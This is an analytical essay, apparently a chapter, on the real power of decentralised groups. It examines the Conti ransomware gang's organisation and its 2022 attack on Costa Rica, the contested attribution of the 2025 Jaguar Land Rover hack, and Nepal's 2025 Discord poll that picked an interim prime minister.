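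Outsiders know how Conti worked because its internal chats were leaked during the war in Ukraine. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded, Conti's leaders declared their "full support" for the invasion. They softened the statement within hours, according to The Cipher Brief's *Fighting Back Against the Ransomware Gangs*, but two days later an anonymous Twitter account began publishing the chats. The Cipher Brief attributes the leak to furious Ukrainian members, while Gray and colleagues attribute it to a Ukrainian security researcher.

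Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, count 168,740 messages among 450 user names over 20 months, with a gap of about ten weeks. That is not a headcount, because one person could use several names and many people came and went. A better guide to the size of the staff is a message in which a manager called mango described his teams to the gang's leader, stern. Gray and colleagues reproduce the list:

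| Team | People | Monthly salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 |
| Reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works) | 16 | $23,347 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 |

This adds up to 81 people and $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. Mango oversaw only development and infrastructure, so the whole gang was larger, though nobody has established how large.

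Conti also had a personnel department, offices and bonus payments, according to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture*. Recruiters looked for programmers and administrators on ordinary Russian job sites, and the department spent thousands of dollars a month on subscriptions to such sites, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported. One recruiter told a developer that the company tested security "for big clients". Some employees wondered why they were paid in cryptocurrency and why nobody would tell them their employer's name. Lying to applicants meant that some staff had never agreed to join a gang, but it let Conti recruit from the legal labour market, where skilled people are much easier to find than on criminal forums.

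Conti's structure fits Coase's theory of the firm. It employed salaried staff under managers for routine work and paid affiliates for results. Authority inside the gang rested on money. Gray and colleagues found that the five best-connected users were all managers, and that the leading users approved salaries and expenses. Conti's chats look nothing like the all-channel network, in which every member can contact every other, that Arquilla and Ronfeldt thought hardest to destroy. Only about 2% of the possible sender-and-recipient pairs ever exchanged a message, and the median user wrote to two people, although some staff also talked on other servers. Cornell and colleagues add that the most active users remained visible throughout each phase of the gang's life, while people at the edges kept changing. Scattered Spider, a later and much looser group of hackers, had no comparable chain of command.

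The managers did not have full control. A senior developer, reshaev, told a probable affiliate who had attacked a sports treatment centre that Conti's policy ruled out healthcare targets. Conti attacked Ireland's national health service despite this policy.

Conti's profits are harder to estimate. Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million in confirmed and likely Conti ransoms, against $31.2 million in salaries and other expenses. But the ransom total includes the affiliates' share. If Conti kept only 20%, it received about $15.6 million, half of what it spent. The most likely explanation is that many ransoms are missing from the data. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that Conti took $180 million in 2021 alone, and 20% of that would be $36 million. The gang could also draw on money left over from Ryuk, an earlier ransomware operation by the same people.

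### April to June 2022

Sources date the start of the attack on Costa Rica anywhere from 12 to 18 April. The government's emergency decree, printed in the official gazette La Gaceta (2022), gives Tuesday 12 April. The intelligence firm AdvIntel says it learned of the intrusion on 14 April. The news site Q Costa Rica reports that the science ministry warned the finance ministry on Sunday 17 April. The finance ministry told the public the following evening. The tax authority's *Resolución DGT-R-047-2022* (Dirección General de Tributación, 2022) counts the disruption from 18 April. These dates are compatible if the intruders were inside for several days before anyone noticed them or they did visible damage.

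Conti's public messages credited the attack to "unc1756", who may have been one person or several. On 18 April a user of that name offered $500 or more on a Russian-language crime forum for access to "special networks" in Costa Rica, such as the finance ministry's. Conti demanded $10 million from the government. Intruders soon also defaced the science ministry's website and stole the contents of an email server at the national weather institute.

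Rodrigo Chaves became president on 8 May and declared a national emergency the same day, signing decree 43542 with two of his ministers. Some accounts date the declaration to 11 May, when the decree took effect. Under its last article it took effect on publication, and the Procuraduría General de la República's *Resumen Gacetario N° 3932* (2022), a government index, confirms that La Gaceta published it on 11 May. The decree covers the entire public sector and puts the presidency in charge of the response. It also authorises public bodies, from ministries to municipalities, to transfer money to the national emergency fund.

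Costa Rica refused to pay, and Conti doubled its demand to $20 million. Conti also called on citizens to change their government, which had been in office for only days, and threatened to overthrow it. Chaves said the country was at war. He also said Conti had collaborators inside Costa Rica, but offered no evidence. On 20 May Conti published more than 670 gigabytes of government data.

On 31 May a gang called Hive attacked the social security fund, which runs the public health service. *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case summary by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, puts Hive's ransom demand at $5 million. The summary counts 27 targeted institutions across both gangs' attacks, so Conti alone may have targeted fewer. KrebsOnSecurity reported that experts saw good reason to believe the same criminals were behind both attacks. Twice within a week, Conti and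 Hive had claimed to have hacked the same companies. Hive denied any connection to Conti.

### What stopped working

The finance ministry collects taxes and pays public employees, according to a Council of Europe document, so one intrusion disrupted money coming in and going out. Officials shut down the systems for filing taxes and processing imports and exports. On 20 April, the ministry's head of information technology said it had backups but no other system on which it could immediately continue its services, according to *Tras más de 72 horas, Hacienda desconoce impacto y alcance del hackeo* (2022), on the news site AmeliaRueda.com.

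The best-known estimate of the damage, $125 million in the first 48 hours, came from Costa Rica's chamber of foreign trade, whose members had an interest in showing how badly the stoppage hurt them. The chamber published it on 19 April, a day after the ministry disclosed the attack, so the figure must be partly a projection. It may count delayed shipments as well as lost trade.

The duration of the outages is better documented. Q Costa Rica's *TICA platform remains down two months after Conti cyberattack* reported that two months after the 18 April attack, the customs system was still down and the ministry had no date for its return. By then the online tax system had been back for weeks. The accounting firm EY notes that, for counting legal deadlines, the tax authority treated the system as having returned on 26 June, when officials formally announced it, though taxpayers had probably been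 using it before then.

The ministry postponed the deadline for filing taxes. The shutdown left 3,160 teachers without their pay, and the government agreed to advance them the money. A Costa Rican security consultant told KrebsOnSecurity (2022) that after Hive's attack, clinics went back to paper forms and some small rural health centres closed. Hive's software reached at least 30 of about 1,500 government servers, but the damage spread well beyond those machines because the social security fund shut down all its critical systems in response.

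### Did a gang rival a state?

Conti did come close to causing the kind of disruption a hostile state might. Blocking a country's customs offices would once have taken ships or soldiers. If the trade chamber's estimate is right, two days of the attack cost Costa Rica as much as mango's 81 people would have earned in about 70 years. Ransomware groups also tried to extort 15 government agencies in Brazil, nine in Argentina and six in Colombia, according to a 90-day count from gangs' leak sites cited by KrebsOnSecurity.

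Conti's ability to disrupt the government did not give it the power to govern. It couldn't collect the taxes that it had stopped the ministry from collecting, and it had no officials to take over if the government fell. Analysts dismissed its threat to overthrow the government as empty. The ransom and a change of government both required Costa Ricans to cooperate, and neither the government nor the public did what Conti asked. The attack temporarily strengthened the executive, since the decree concentrated control of the response in the presidency and loosened the usual spending rules.

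Refusing to pay was expensive. The first demand was less than a tenth of the trade chamber's estimate of two days' losses. But paying would not have undone the losses so far, and the gang could still have kept or sold the stolen data. Other gangs would also have learned that Costa Rica pays. The government had help from Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain, so its survival is partly evidence of what allies and a large software company can do for a small state.

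If AdvIntel is right, Costa Rica's refusal to pay is a weaker test of whether states can resist extortion, because Conti's leaders hardly expected to succeed. The firm told KrebsOnSecurity that it had seen internal messages in which getting paid was not the goal. It believed the leaders were already winding the gang down and moving their best people elsewhere, and wanted a spectacular attack to make Conti look active in the meantime.

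This explanation fits the gang's breakup within weeks. It also fits the publicity Conti sought for its threats, which would be an odd way to persuade a new president to pay quietly. But it relies on AdvIntel's description and interpretation of the gang's messages. The doubled demand and the advertisement for access look more like an ordinary attempt to make money. Both explanations could be true because Conti worked with affiliates, and whoever was behind unc1756 may have wanted the ransom while the leaders wanted the attention.

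### What Conti depended on

Conti needed victims to be able to pay a group operating under its name. Before the war, a company whose files Conti had encrypted could treat the ransom as a business decision. After Conti declared support for Russia, the company's lawyers had to consider that the money might reach someone under American sanctions. In the earlier example, the company would pay 1 million to avoid a loss of 3 million. If paying also carries a one-in-four chance of a 10 million penalty, its expected cost rises to 3.5 million, and the company should refuse even if the key is certain to work.

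AdvIntel says that Conti became largely unable to collect ransoms for this reason. The possibility of a penalty caused most of the effect, since the United States and Britain did not sanction seven people from Trickbot, a malware operation whose staff overlapped with Conti's, until February 2023. Security software had also become good at detecting Conti's encryption program, according to Tech Newsday (2022), and on 6 May 2022 the United States offered up to $10 million for information on the gang's leaders. Conti's name had become a liability, whereas a well-known name on the drug markets was worth carrying from site to site. The gang's members could drop the name by using another.

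Conti also depended on payment channels. Victims had to buy Bitcoin somewhere, and over 90% of the ransom money that Gray and colleagues identified came from two sources, the American exchange Gemini and a cluster of addresses whose owner they could not identify. Conti's own people also moved millions of dollars through Gemini and Binance, which check their customers' identities. These exchanges help investigators trace money, but they are a less promising place to stop ransoms. Most people who buy Bitcoin to pay a ransom are victims trying to save their businesses, and if one exchange turns them away, they can try another.

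The tolerance of the Russian authorities was much harder to replace. American prosecutors say a successor group run by a former Conti leader worked from an office building in St Petersburg and included several former Russian law enforcement officers. These connections brought it recruits, exemption from compulsory military service and freedom from taxes, according to The Record's *Conti, Akira ransomware affiliate given 8-year sentence*. Gangs appear to offer something in return. *Inside LockBit* observes that LockBit's handling of Russian victims suggests it avoids interfering with them.

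The prosecutors' account is evidence of protection, but it does not establish that Russian officials ordered the attack on Costa Rica. Conti could carry out the attack without such an order. A gang with 81 people in one division alone needs a place where it can employ staff for years without police interference. Conti's power over foreign governments therefore depended on another government's decision not to act. The leaders exposed this arrangement when they sided with Russia, and they lost their secrecy and much of their income as a result.

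### The same people under other names

AdvIntel expected Conti to change from a rigid hierarchy into a coalition of roughly equal groups. In 2022, Conti's leaders and main affiliates were already moving into Hive, Karakurt, BlackByte and other gangs. CyberScoop's *Conti ransomware crew member sentenced to four years in prison* describes three main branches of Conti: Zeon, Black Basta, and Quantum, which became Royal and then, in 2024, BlackSuit. Police forces from several countries shut down Hive in January 2023.

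Prosecutors have had to rely on former members living outside Russia or leaving it. Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian who joined Conti in 2021, was living in Ireland when police arrested him in July 2023. They found him asleep within reach of an open laptop running Cobalt Strike, a commercial security tool that criminals often misuse. He admitted holding data stolen from 12 victims, and on 10 September 2026 a judge in Tennessee sentenced him to 48 months in prison. American prosecutors charged four other alleged members in 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's page *Conti Ransomware*, which tracks both cases, lists no trial or sentence for them.

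Deniss Zolotarjovs, a Latvian who lived in Moscow, negotiated for the St Petersburg group, which called itself Karakurt among other names. He studied stolen data for ways to frighten victims, but did not break into networks himself. He took 10% of the ransoms he negotiated, which intermediaries eventually converted into roubles. When a children's healthcare company would not pay, he urged his colleagues to leak or sell the patients' records. Police arrested him in the country of Georgia in December 2023, and on 4 May 2026 a judge in Ohio sentenced him to 102 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Global ransomware group negotiator involved in $56 million cyberattacks sentenced*.

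While Zolotarjovs worked for it, from June 2021 to March 2023, the group attacked at least 53 victims and caused more than $56 million in losses, including nearly $3 million in ransom payments. Prosecutors consider these totals a severe undercount. On these figures, the group caused about $19 in losses for every dollar it collected, and, as in Costa Rica, it was far easier to cause harm than to get paid.

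The business has continued despite the convictions. Prosecutors told the Ohio court that the group "remains active and prolific" and that Zolotarjovs is its only member to have faced an American judge. The group's names included Akira, which incident responders at Google ranked as the second most frequently observed malware family of 2025. The prosecutors had asked for a 126-month sentence for Zolotarjovs, partly because they expected him to return to Russia after his release and resume the same work.

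## Scattered Spider and the Jaguar Land Rover attack: who was responsible

Scattered Spider is a cybersecurity firm's name for a loose network of mostly young, English-speaking hackers who break into large organisations, often for ransom. When an attack halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in August 2025, a group using part of that name claimed responsibility, and much of the press took the claim seriously. Ten months later the New York Times reported that investigators blamed a Russian group instead. Conti had claimed responsibility for the attack on Costa Rica, so the dispute there was mostly about motive, but the difficulty at JLR is attribution (establishing who carried out an attack). Without attribution, nobody can say how powerful a network like Scattered Spider is.

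### A network without managers

The hackers know one another through "The Com", an online scene spread across chat groups on Telegram and Discord, according to ReadWrite's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced after hack linked to MGM*. They use it to share techniques, recruit accomplices and coordinate attacks. Unlike Conti, Scattered Spider has no known salaried staff or managers. London prosecutors called it more a pattern of behaviour than a defined group, according to Geo News' *'Scattered Spider' hackers jailed for London transport cyberattack* (2026).

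Scattered Spider's methods don't require a paid staff of programmers like Conti's. Help Net Security's *Scattered Spider members jailed over Transport for London hack* (2026) describes how they phone a company's help desk, pose as an employee and ask for a new password. They also send staff repeated login requests until somebody approves one. In a SIM swap, they redirect a victim's phone number to their own device to receive the victim's login codes. It helps to sound like a colleague. Soon after the JLR attack, Mott called the recent prominence of attackers who speak fluent English and know British corporate culture a "distinct concern" (*Gareth Mott comments on the Jaguar Land Rover cyber incident*).

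The network had organisers of a kind. According to KrebsOnSecurity, prosecutors say that Thalha Jubair, a Londoner, helped run Star Chat, a Telegram channel whose members stole logins from phone company employees and sold SIM swaps. A hacker who wanted a victim's codes could buy a swap without learning the technique or joining a gang. In Coase's terms, this was a market rather than a firm. Whoever ran the channel could presumably remove people from it, which would have given them the unofficial authority that Freeman found in groups without leaders.

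### What prosecutors allege and what hackers have admitted

In September 2025, prosecutors in New Jersey unsealed an indictment of Jubair. They allege that he and other members committed fraud and money laundering in connection with 120 network intrusions involving 47 American organisations between May 2022 and September 2025. They also allege that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms, or about $2.4 million per organisation. The total would exceed the ransoms that Gray and colleagues traced to Conti, though the researchers probably missed many. No court has tested these figures.

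Members have admitted to smaller crimes. Noah Urban, from Florida, pleaded guilty to wire fraud and conspiracy, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison and ordered him to repay $13 million. Tyler Buchanan, who is British, pleaded guilty in April 2026 over a wave of fraudulent text messages in 2022. The American government says that he, Jubair and others used the passwords they collected to steal at least $8 million in cryptocurrency. Buchanan's sentencing was due on 2 October 2026. Three people indicted with him still faced charges in June.

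The main British case concerned Transport for London (TfL), the city's public transport authority. Jubair, 20, and Owen Flowers, 18, pleaded guilty on 22 June 2026, the day their trial was due to start, according to UKNIP's *Teen hackers who crippled TfL in £29m cyber attack jailed*. Flowers also admitted conspiring to hack two American healthcare providers.

Jubair and Flowers were 18 and 17 when they broke into TfL on 31 August 2024. They worked for up to 16 hours a day, Jubair from his parents' flat and Flowers from his grandmother's home. LBC's *TfL cyber-criminals behind 'Britain’s biggest transport hack' jailed for 11 years* reports that they used stolen employee data and tricked the help desk into resetting a password. They then worked their way up to the highest level of access in TfL's account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The prosecutor said the attack ended only because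 TfL shut down its own computers.

The attack affected 148 systems, and all 27,000 employees had to reset their passwords in person. Disabled and elderly passengers lost the booking system for their door-to-door service. Repairs took six months and cost £29 million, and TfL claims a further £10 million in lost income. Investigators estimated that a complete outage of London's transport could have cost up to £56 billion. The two men may well have had the access to cause an outage, but it is unclear whether they could have kept the network closed long enough to do that much damage.

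On 16 July 2026 a judge sentenced each of them to five and a half years in prison. Jubair's barrister had argued that older criminals groomed him, and compared him to Oliver Twist. The judge replied that there was "no Fagan in this case" and found that the main motive was "selfish bravado". Because both men confessed, the case is unusually firm evidence of how much damage a very small group can do, even without a boss or a business plan.

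### Five weeks without production

JLR employs 34,000 people in Britain and supports another 120,000 jobs through its suppliers. It was attacked on 31 August 2025, exactly a year after the TfL break-in began. *Probe links Russia to Jaguar hack that caused $2.5 bn hit*, a New York Times report by Goldman, Bradley and colleagues, describes how JLR shut down its systems within hours. The shutdown stopped factories in England, Brazil, China, India and Slovakia, but kept the attackers from taking over the whole network. As at TfL and Costa Rica's social security fund, the victim's own defence caused much of the stoppage.

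The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents by severity, estimated that the attack cost Britain £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. The attackers had broken into only JLR, and the others were affected because they supplied JLR or sold its cars. JLR has nearly a thousand direct suppliers, which in turn rely on thousands more. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one took out a loan backed by someone's personal assets.

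The centre had little technical information about the attack, so it modelled the loss from the drop in production. British plants made nearly 5,000 fewer vehicles each week, which cost JLR £108 million a week in fixed costs and lost profit, or £540 million over five weeks. The centre assumed that output would rise in a straight line from 8 October to full production in early January 2026. Over those 13 weeks or so, the average loss would be half the weekly figure, which adds about £700 million. The model also includes the losses of suppliers and dealers and the cost of rebuilding JLR's computer systems. It allows for some of the lost production being made up later, but leaves out losses abroad.

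The assumption about recovery now looks too pessimistic, because Goldman and colleagues report that production was back to normal by mid-November. A straight-line recovery over five and a half weeks would add only about £300 million, and the suppliers' losses would also shrink because the model ties them to the same schedule. The true cost may therefore be below £1.6 billion. The centre, which used information available on 17 October, had warned that the cost could be higher than it estimated if the attack had damaged factory equipment.

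JLR reported a loss of about $350 million from the disruption, according to The Star's *Inside the US$2.5bil cyberattack that shut down Jaguar Land Rover* (2026). That is far less than JLR's expected share of the £1.9 billion, which Auto Express puts at half. The figures probably count different things, since profit lost on cars that were never built is not recorded as a cost in a company's accounts.

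The stoppage slowed British manufacturing in the third quarter of 2025. The £1.9 billion loss is only about 0.06% of Britain's annual output of roughly £3 trillion, but it is remarkably large for a break-in at one company.

The government responded with a £1.5 billion loan guarantee. According to the security news site teiss, the state would cover most of a commercial loan if JLR failed to repay it, so taxpayers took on a risk rather than spending the money. JLR also set up its own scheme to pay suppliers in advance. Wise reports in *JLR sales surge since cyber attack but restructuring costs weigh on earnings* that a year later JLR's quarterly revenue was up by a fifth and it had made a small profit before exceptional items. The attack disrupted a national industry for about two and a half months, and there are no reports that whoever carried it out received any money for it.

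### How the blame moved

A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters said on Telegram that it had carried out the attack. Its name combined those of known criminal groups, including Scattered Spider and Lapsus$. The claim was plausible, since Scattered Spider was the main suspect in the extortion of Marks & Spencer and other British retailers that spring. In September 2025 the business minister Chris Bryant would neither confirm nor deny that a state was involved, according to AJ Bell's *Minister cannot say if Jaguar Land Rover cyber hit was state-sponsored*.

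In October, LBC, citing The Telegraph, reported that investigators were looking into Russian involvement. Later that month, Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* still linked the attack to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters.

The New York Times report of June 2026 cites five unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who said a Russian group was responsible. Four of them said British and American investigators had found that the attackers differed from the hacking collective in method and motive. The attacks on retailers began with phishing (messages that trick people into revealing their passwords) and led to ransom demands. JLR's attackers instead exploited weaknesses in ageing technology, waited inside the network and then released ransomware with an encryption method that some of the experts had never seen.

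Ashish Shrestha, JLR's security chief at the time, supported part of this account on the record. He said that the attackers had not deceived any staff, but he did not confirm who they were (Muncaster, 2026, *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*). However, a Jordanian hacker known as "Rey", who sells access to other people's networks, had published an internal JLR address in June 2025. Goldman and colleagues report that the Russians were already inside by then. With more than one intruder in the network, a claimant could have shown real inside knowledge of JLR without having shut it down.

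The Russian group's relationship with the Russian state remains unclear. Investigators were still examining whether the Kremlin had ordered the attack or tacitly approved it, and the Kremlin's spokesman said, "We don't know anything about this." Russian intelligence had previously used Evil Corp, a Moscow crime syndicate, for attacks and espionage against NATO countries, according to Britain's National Crime Agency. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told Muncaster that the unusual ransomware and the timing, just before JLR delivered new models to dealers, also suggested Kremlin involvement. But attacking before a product launch also gives an extortionist more leverage, as does using ransomware designed, like this one, to encrypt a company's backups.

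The most common argument for sabotage is that the attackers made no ransom demand. In *What's in a Norm?*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Leiserson (2026) argues that attackers who wanted money would have used the publicity to press JLR for it. But the attackers warned JLR not to involve the British authorities and said they would be in touch within 72 hours. JLR brought in investigators anyway, and Shrestha says his team never contacted the attackers. The attackers may have been planning to demand a ransom, then lost access to the network or decided that JLR would not pay.

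The lack of a ransom demand may be weaker evidence of a state attack if the victim called the police and shut the attackers out, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an analyst starts with a 25% chance that a state ordered the attack. If 90% of acts of state sabotage involve no ransom demand, compared with 10% of criminal attacks, the lack of a demand raises that chance to 75%. But if 60% of criminal gangs would also make no demand after a victim had called the police and shut them out, the chance rises only to about 33%.

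Leiserson thinks Russians very likely carried out the attack but is less certain that they were connected to the Russian government. He had called it a "criminal intrusion" in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (2025). His newer position fits the evidence well, though neither JLR nor any government has confirmed the newspaper's account.

### Silence from London

In October 2026, UNN's *Russia suspected of large-scale cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover* relayed a Telegraph report that a former British minister had called the attack "state-sponsored". This was Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, whom UNN misnames and describes as a former defence secretary. Carns made the remark in July, after leaving office, at an event held by the think tank Chatham House. He said that he was not relying on an official defence ministry assessment. He reasoned that an attack on this scale could hardly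 have happened without the knowledge of the state the hackers worked from. This is an argument that the state tolerated the hackers, as seems to have happened with Conti, but it does not show that the state sponsored them.

The government had named nobody when the remark became public, and there is no sign that it has since. The National Cyber Security Centre's annual review of November 2026 cites the disruption at JLR, but a summary by the trade association techUK, *NCSC Annual Review*, mentions no culprit. Britain announced 17 new sanctions in December, which the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK targets Kremlin’s attempts to weaponise space with new round of sanctions* presented as a response to the war in Ukraine.

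Leiserson argues that this silence invites more attacks, because Russian hackers will expect to escape detection if they believe Britain still doesn't know who did it, and to escape punishment if they believe it knows and has said nothing. He adds that Britain need not prove that the Kremlin ordered the attack, because UN members have agreed not to knowingly let people use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations.

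A public accusation, however, could damage a criminal investigation or expose how British intelligence obtained its information, and it would create pressure to retaliate. Britain may also have acted without saying so publicly. In UNN's *Britain is conducting offensive cyber operations against Russia*, the general in charge of British cyber forces confirms that they operate against Russia, but he gives no details and does not connect those operations with JLR.

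### Why claims are a poor guide to power

Anonymity lets a group claim power it doesn't have and lets a state hide power it uses. Claiming a famous attack takes almost no effort, and a frightening name can attract recruits and make the next victim quicker to pay. The real attackers could expose a false claim, but if they want to stay hidden, it helps them to leave the claim unchallenged. Anyone can boast on Telegram without proof, whereas a ransomware gang can prove its responsibility by decrypting one of the victim's files, much as drug sellers used their secret keys to prove who they were.

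A state has the opposite incentive. Kaiser argues that governments borrow criminal methods partly because doubt about who is responsible leads to a weaker response than an open attack would. The attacker gives up the credit and the ability to make an explicit threat in return for a lower risk of punishment.

A list of powerful actors based on public claims could therefore be badly wrong. The TfL attack, which Scattered Spider members have admitted, cost about £39 million. Attributing the JLR attack to the network as well would add a loss roughly 50 times as large. LBC's report of the July 2026 sentencing still linked Scattered Spider to JLR, weeks after the New York Times story.

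The error would also distort the larger debate about whether networks spread power. If the Russian state ordered the attack, blaming a loose collective would suggest that a few young hackers had gained power that a large state was actually exercising. If a Russian gang acted for itself, the mistake would be less serious, because it would only confuse one small group with another. Even so, the list would leave out the state whose tolerance the gang probably needed.

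Few organisations can identify attackers. Goldman and colleagues report that JLR did not know who had attacked it until Microsoft, which had been tracking the Russian group, told it days later. The public waited ten months and then had to rely on anonymous sources. This resembles the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman describe, except that a company did the watching rather than a state.

### Who the police can reach

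The arrests show that police can catch members of a network that has no managers. Britain's National Crime Agency says its investigation "severely disrupted" the threat from Scattered Spider. The group's members are easier to arrest than Conti's because many live in Britain or the United States. The bravado that drove Jubair and Flowers also helped convict them, because Jubair livestreamed the TfL hack to Flowers and police found the video on Flowers's laptop.

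It is less clear that arrests stop the people involved. Jubair had been convicted in 2023 of hacking and blackmailing the chipmaker Nvidia as part of Lapsus$ before he broke into TfL. Police first arrested Flowers on 6 September 2024, three days after the TfL attack ended, and the prosecutor said he later attempted further hacks from prison. The attacks on British retailers came in spring 2025. City of London Police now want courts to be able to restrict convicted hackers' use of technology after release.

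Court records are much better evidence than boasts, but they mostly cover hackers whom Western police can arrest. A gang that stays in Russia may never appear in them, however much damage it does.

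## Nepal in 2025: choosing a prime minister on Discord

Discord, one of the chat services Scattered Spider's hackers use, began as a way for people to talk while playing video games. In September 2025, after protests brought down Nepal's government, thousands of young Nepalis used it to debate who should lead the country. Their poll favoured Sushila Karki, a 73-year-old former chief justice, and two days later she became interim prime minister. Unlike Conti, which stopped a government from working but could not replace it, Nepal's protesters apparently did both, although the army and the president also had a say in who took over.

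### Nine days in September

On 4 September the government of K. P. Sharma Oli blocked 26 social media and messaging services, including Facebook, YouTube and X. The government said the companies had failed to register in Nepal (Elcano Royal Institute, *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord*). Many young people thought the real purpose was to stop an online campaign about the luxurious lives of politicians' children. One image showed a young woman with a $2,600 handbag, which is more than most Nepalis earn in a year (Khandekar and Kandel, 2025, *How Gen Z-led protests put Nepal’s 1st female prime minister in power*). The ban also cut families off from relatives working abroad, who send home about a quarter of Nepal's national income.

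On 8 September thousands of people marched on parliament in Kathmandu, and police opened fire. Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord* gives 19 deaths that day, while The New Indian Express' *Nepal marks first anniversary of Gen Z movement* gives 22. The next day larger crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court and politicians' homes. Oli resigned and the army imposed a curfew. The Straits Times' *Nepalis mark a year since deadly protests that toppled government* reports that the unrest killed 76 people in all, and that an official inquiry found 51 of them had died from gunshots.

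The final round of voting on Discord took place on 10 September. President Ram Chandra Paudel swore Karki in on 12 September, and the lower house of parliament was dissolved the same day.

### How the server worked

A Discord server is a group of text and voice channels. Its owner decides who may enter and appoints moderators, who can silence or remove people. The server "Youth Against Corruption" belonged to Hami Nepal ("We Are Nepal"), a volunteer organisation that former DJ Sudan Gurung started after the 2015 earthquake. Protesters had used the server to plan the march of 8 September.

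Sources disagree about whether the government had also banned Discord. Nieman Reports says the initial ban did not cover it, while The Daily Dot's *Are we really deciding Nepal's future on Discord?* says the government blocked it and protesters later regained access. A ban would not have kept determined users out, because many Nepalis were already installing software that disguises a user's location, including Proton VPN, whose downloads rose by 8,000%.

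After Oli fell, the curfew made public meetings illegal and soldiers checked identity papers on the main roads of Kathmandu, but people could still assemble on Discord. *Leaderless and Logged In* (Chowdhury, 2025) describes a seven-hour voice call in which anyone could raise a digital hand and wait to speak, with polls running alongside the discussion. Vijay Rai, an architect who took part, said that people joked in the text chat but were serious when they spoke. In a separate channel, volunteers checked rumours and posted their sources.

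Al Jazeera's *‘More egalitarian’* reports that more than 10,000 people joined one debate and about 6,000 more watched on a YouTube livestream, which the organisers added because others could not get in. Participants questioned the protest leaders and tried to contact possible candidates during the call. The moderators were untrained volunteers. Many participants were unsure what an interim government could legally do, and relied on whoever in the channel seemed to know.

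The debate ended with a vote on five names:

- Sushila Karki, the former chief justice
- Harka Sampang, mayor of the city of Dharan
- Mahabir Pun, founder of the National Innovation Centre
- Sagar Dhakal, an independent politician
- Rastra Bimochan Timalsina, a YouTuber and advocate

### Who voted, and how many

The number of votes is fairly well established. The Daily Star's *Gen Z chose Nepal’s new PM in Discord ahead of official announcement* reports 7,713 ballots, citing the South China Morning Post. Gyawali (2026), in *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election*, gives 7,586 and says Karki won 50% of them. The lower figure may simply be a count from before the poll closed.

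Reports of the server's membership vary much more, partly because it was growing so fast. Chowdhury found that the server had 5,000 participants at first, more than 35,000 at the time of the decision and 160,000 two weeks later. The table shows 7,713 voters as a share of each reported total.

| Group | Size | Share who voted |
|---|---|---|
| Active members, by one report | 40,000 | 19% |
| Members, lowest common figure | 100,000 | 7.7% |
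| Members, by Gyawali's count | 154,300 | 5.0% |
| Members, highest common figure | 160,000 | 4.8% |
| Population of Nepal | 30 million | 0.026% |

Karki's half of the vote came to about 3,860 accounts, or one for every 7,800 Nepalis.

The voters' self-selection is a bigger problem than their small number. A random sample of 7,700 people would measure the opinion of 30 million to within about one percentage point, but these voters needed a good internet connection, some skill with an app designed for gamers, and an invitation. Dridhata Silwal, an activist who joined the call, told Chowdhury that the link was not public and passed from person to person. Rural Nepalis, many of whom are poor and speak local languages, had little chance of taking part.

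Nobody could check who the voters were, either. Nepalis abroad took part, and activists from other countries had joined the movement's servers. If 20 people had each voted for Karki from 20 extra accounts, removing those 400 votes would cut her share from 50% to about 47%. She might still have come first, but without half the vote. Gupta's *The Birth of Modern Democracy at a Constitutional Cost* also mentions reports that hackers interfered with several of that week's polls.

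The moderators may have stopped the count early. *Nepal elects interim PM via Discord vote*, a second-hand report on the cryptocurrency site CryptoRank, says they closed the poll once Karki passed 50%. Stopping at a favourable moment can inflate a candidate's share, but after 7,700 votes chance moves that share by only about half a percentage point. Early closing could therefore have raised Karki's result from 49% to 50%, but it is very unlikely to have raised it from 40% unless later voters would have had very different views.

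Kiran Garimella, who studies online communication at Rutgers University, contrasts the poll with Estonia's online elections, in which a state identity system gives each citizen one vote. The Discord poll protected its voters' identities but provided no way to prove the result. A system like Estonia's requires a working state that voters trust with their names. In Nepal, the police had just shot protesters, and some organisers later deleted posts because of harassment. Some online groups avoid duplicate votes by counting tokens instead of accounts, but that gives the most votes to whoever buys the most tokens.

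### Who made the choice

The organisers had influence before anyone voted, because they drafted the shortlist. It left out Balendra Shah, a rapper who had become mayor of Kathmandu and had many supporters on the server. In an invented example, 45 of 100 voters prefer Shah, 35 prefer Karki and 20 prefer someone else. Karki loses to Shah if he is on the list, but if he is left off, she needs only 16 of his 45 supporters to win a majority.

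Silwal said that Hami Nepal's members favoured Shah, so his absence does not look like a plot against him. Moderators told participants that they could not reach him. He had also declined to lead an interim government, and he later endorsed Karki. Karki's victory is only weak evidence that the organisers didn't dictate the result, because their reported favourite was unavailable.

In *Nepal’s Revolution Wasn’t Televised, but It Was on Discord*, Pein (2025) asks who selected the moderators, who could ban accounts and on what grounds. These questions also remain open. Participants couldn't vote the moderators out, which is the problem Freeman had seen in groups that claimed to have no leaders.

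The organisers also controlled the link to the army. A Nepali scholar who spoke to Chowdhury under a changed name said that the army chief asked the protesters for a representative, and that Hami Nepal stepped forward because nobody else could. He thinks it then used the server to legitimise its own choice. Garimella suspects that a core group had already settled on a respected, neutral figure and used Discord to "stage a public spectacle of ratification". Before Karki's appointment, some members accused Gurung of controlling access to the talks with the army.

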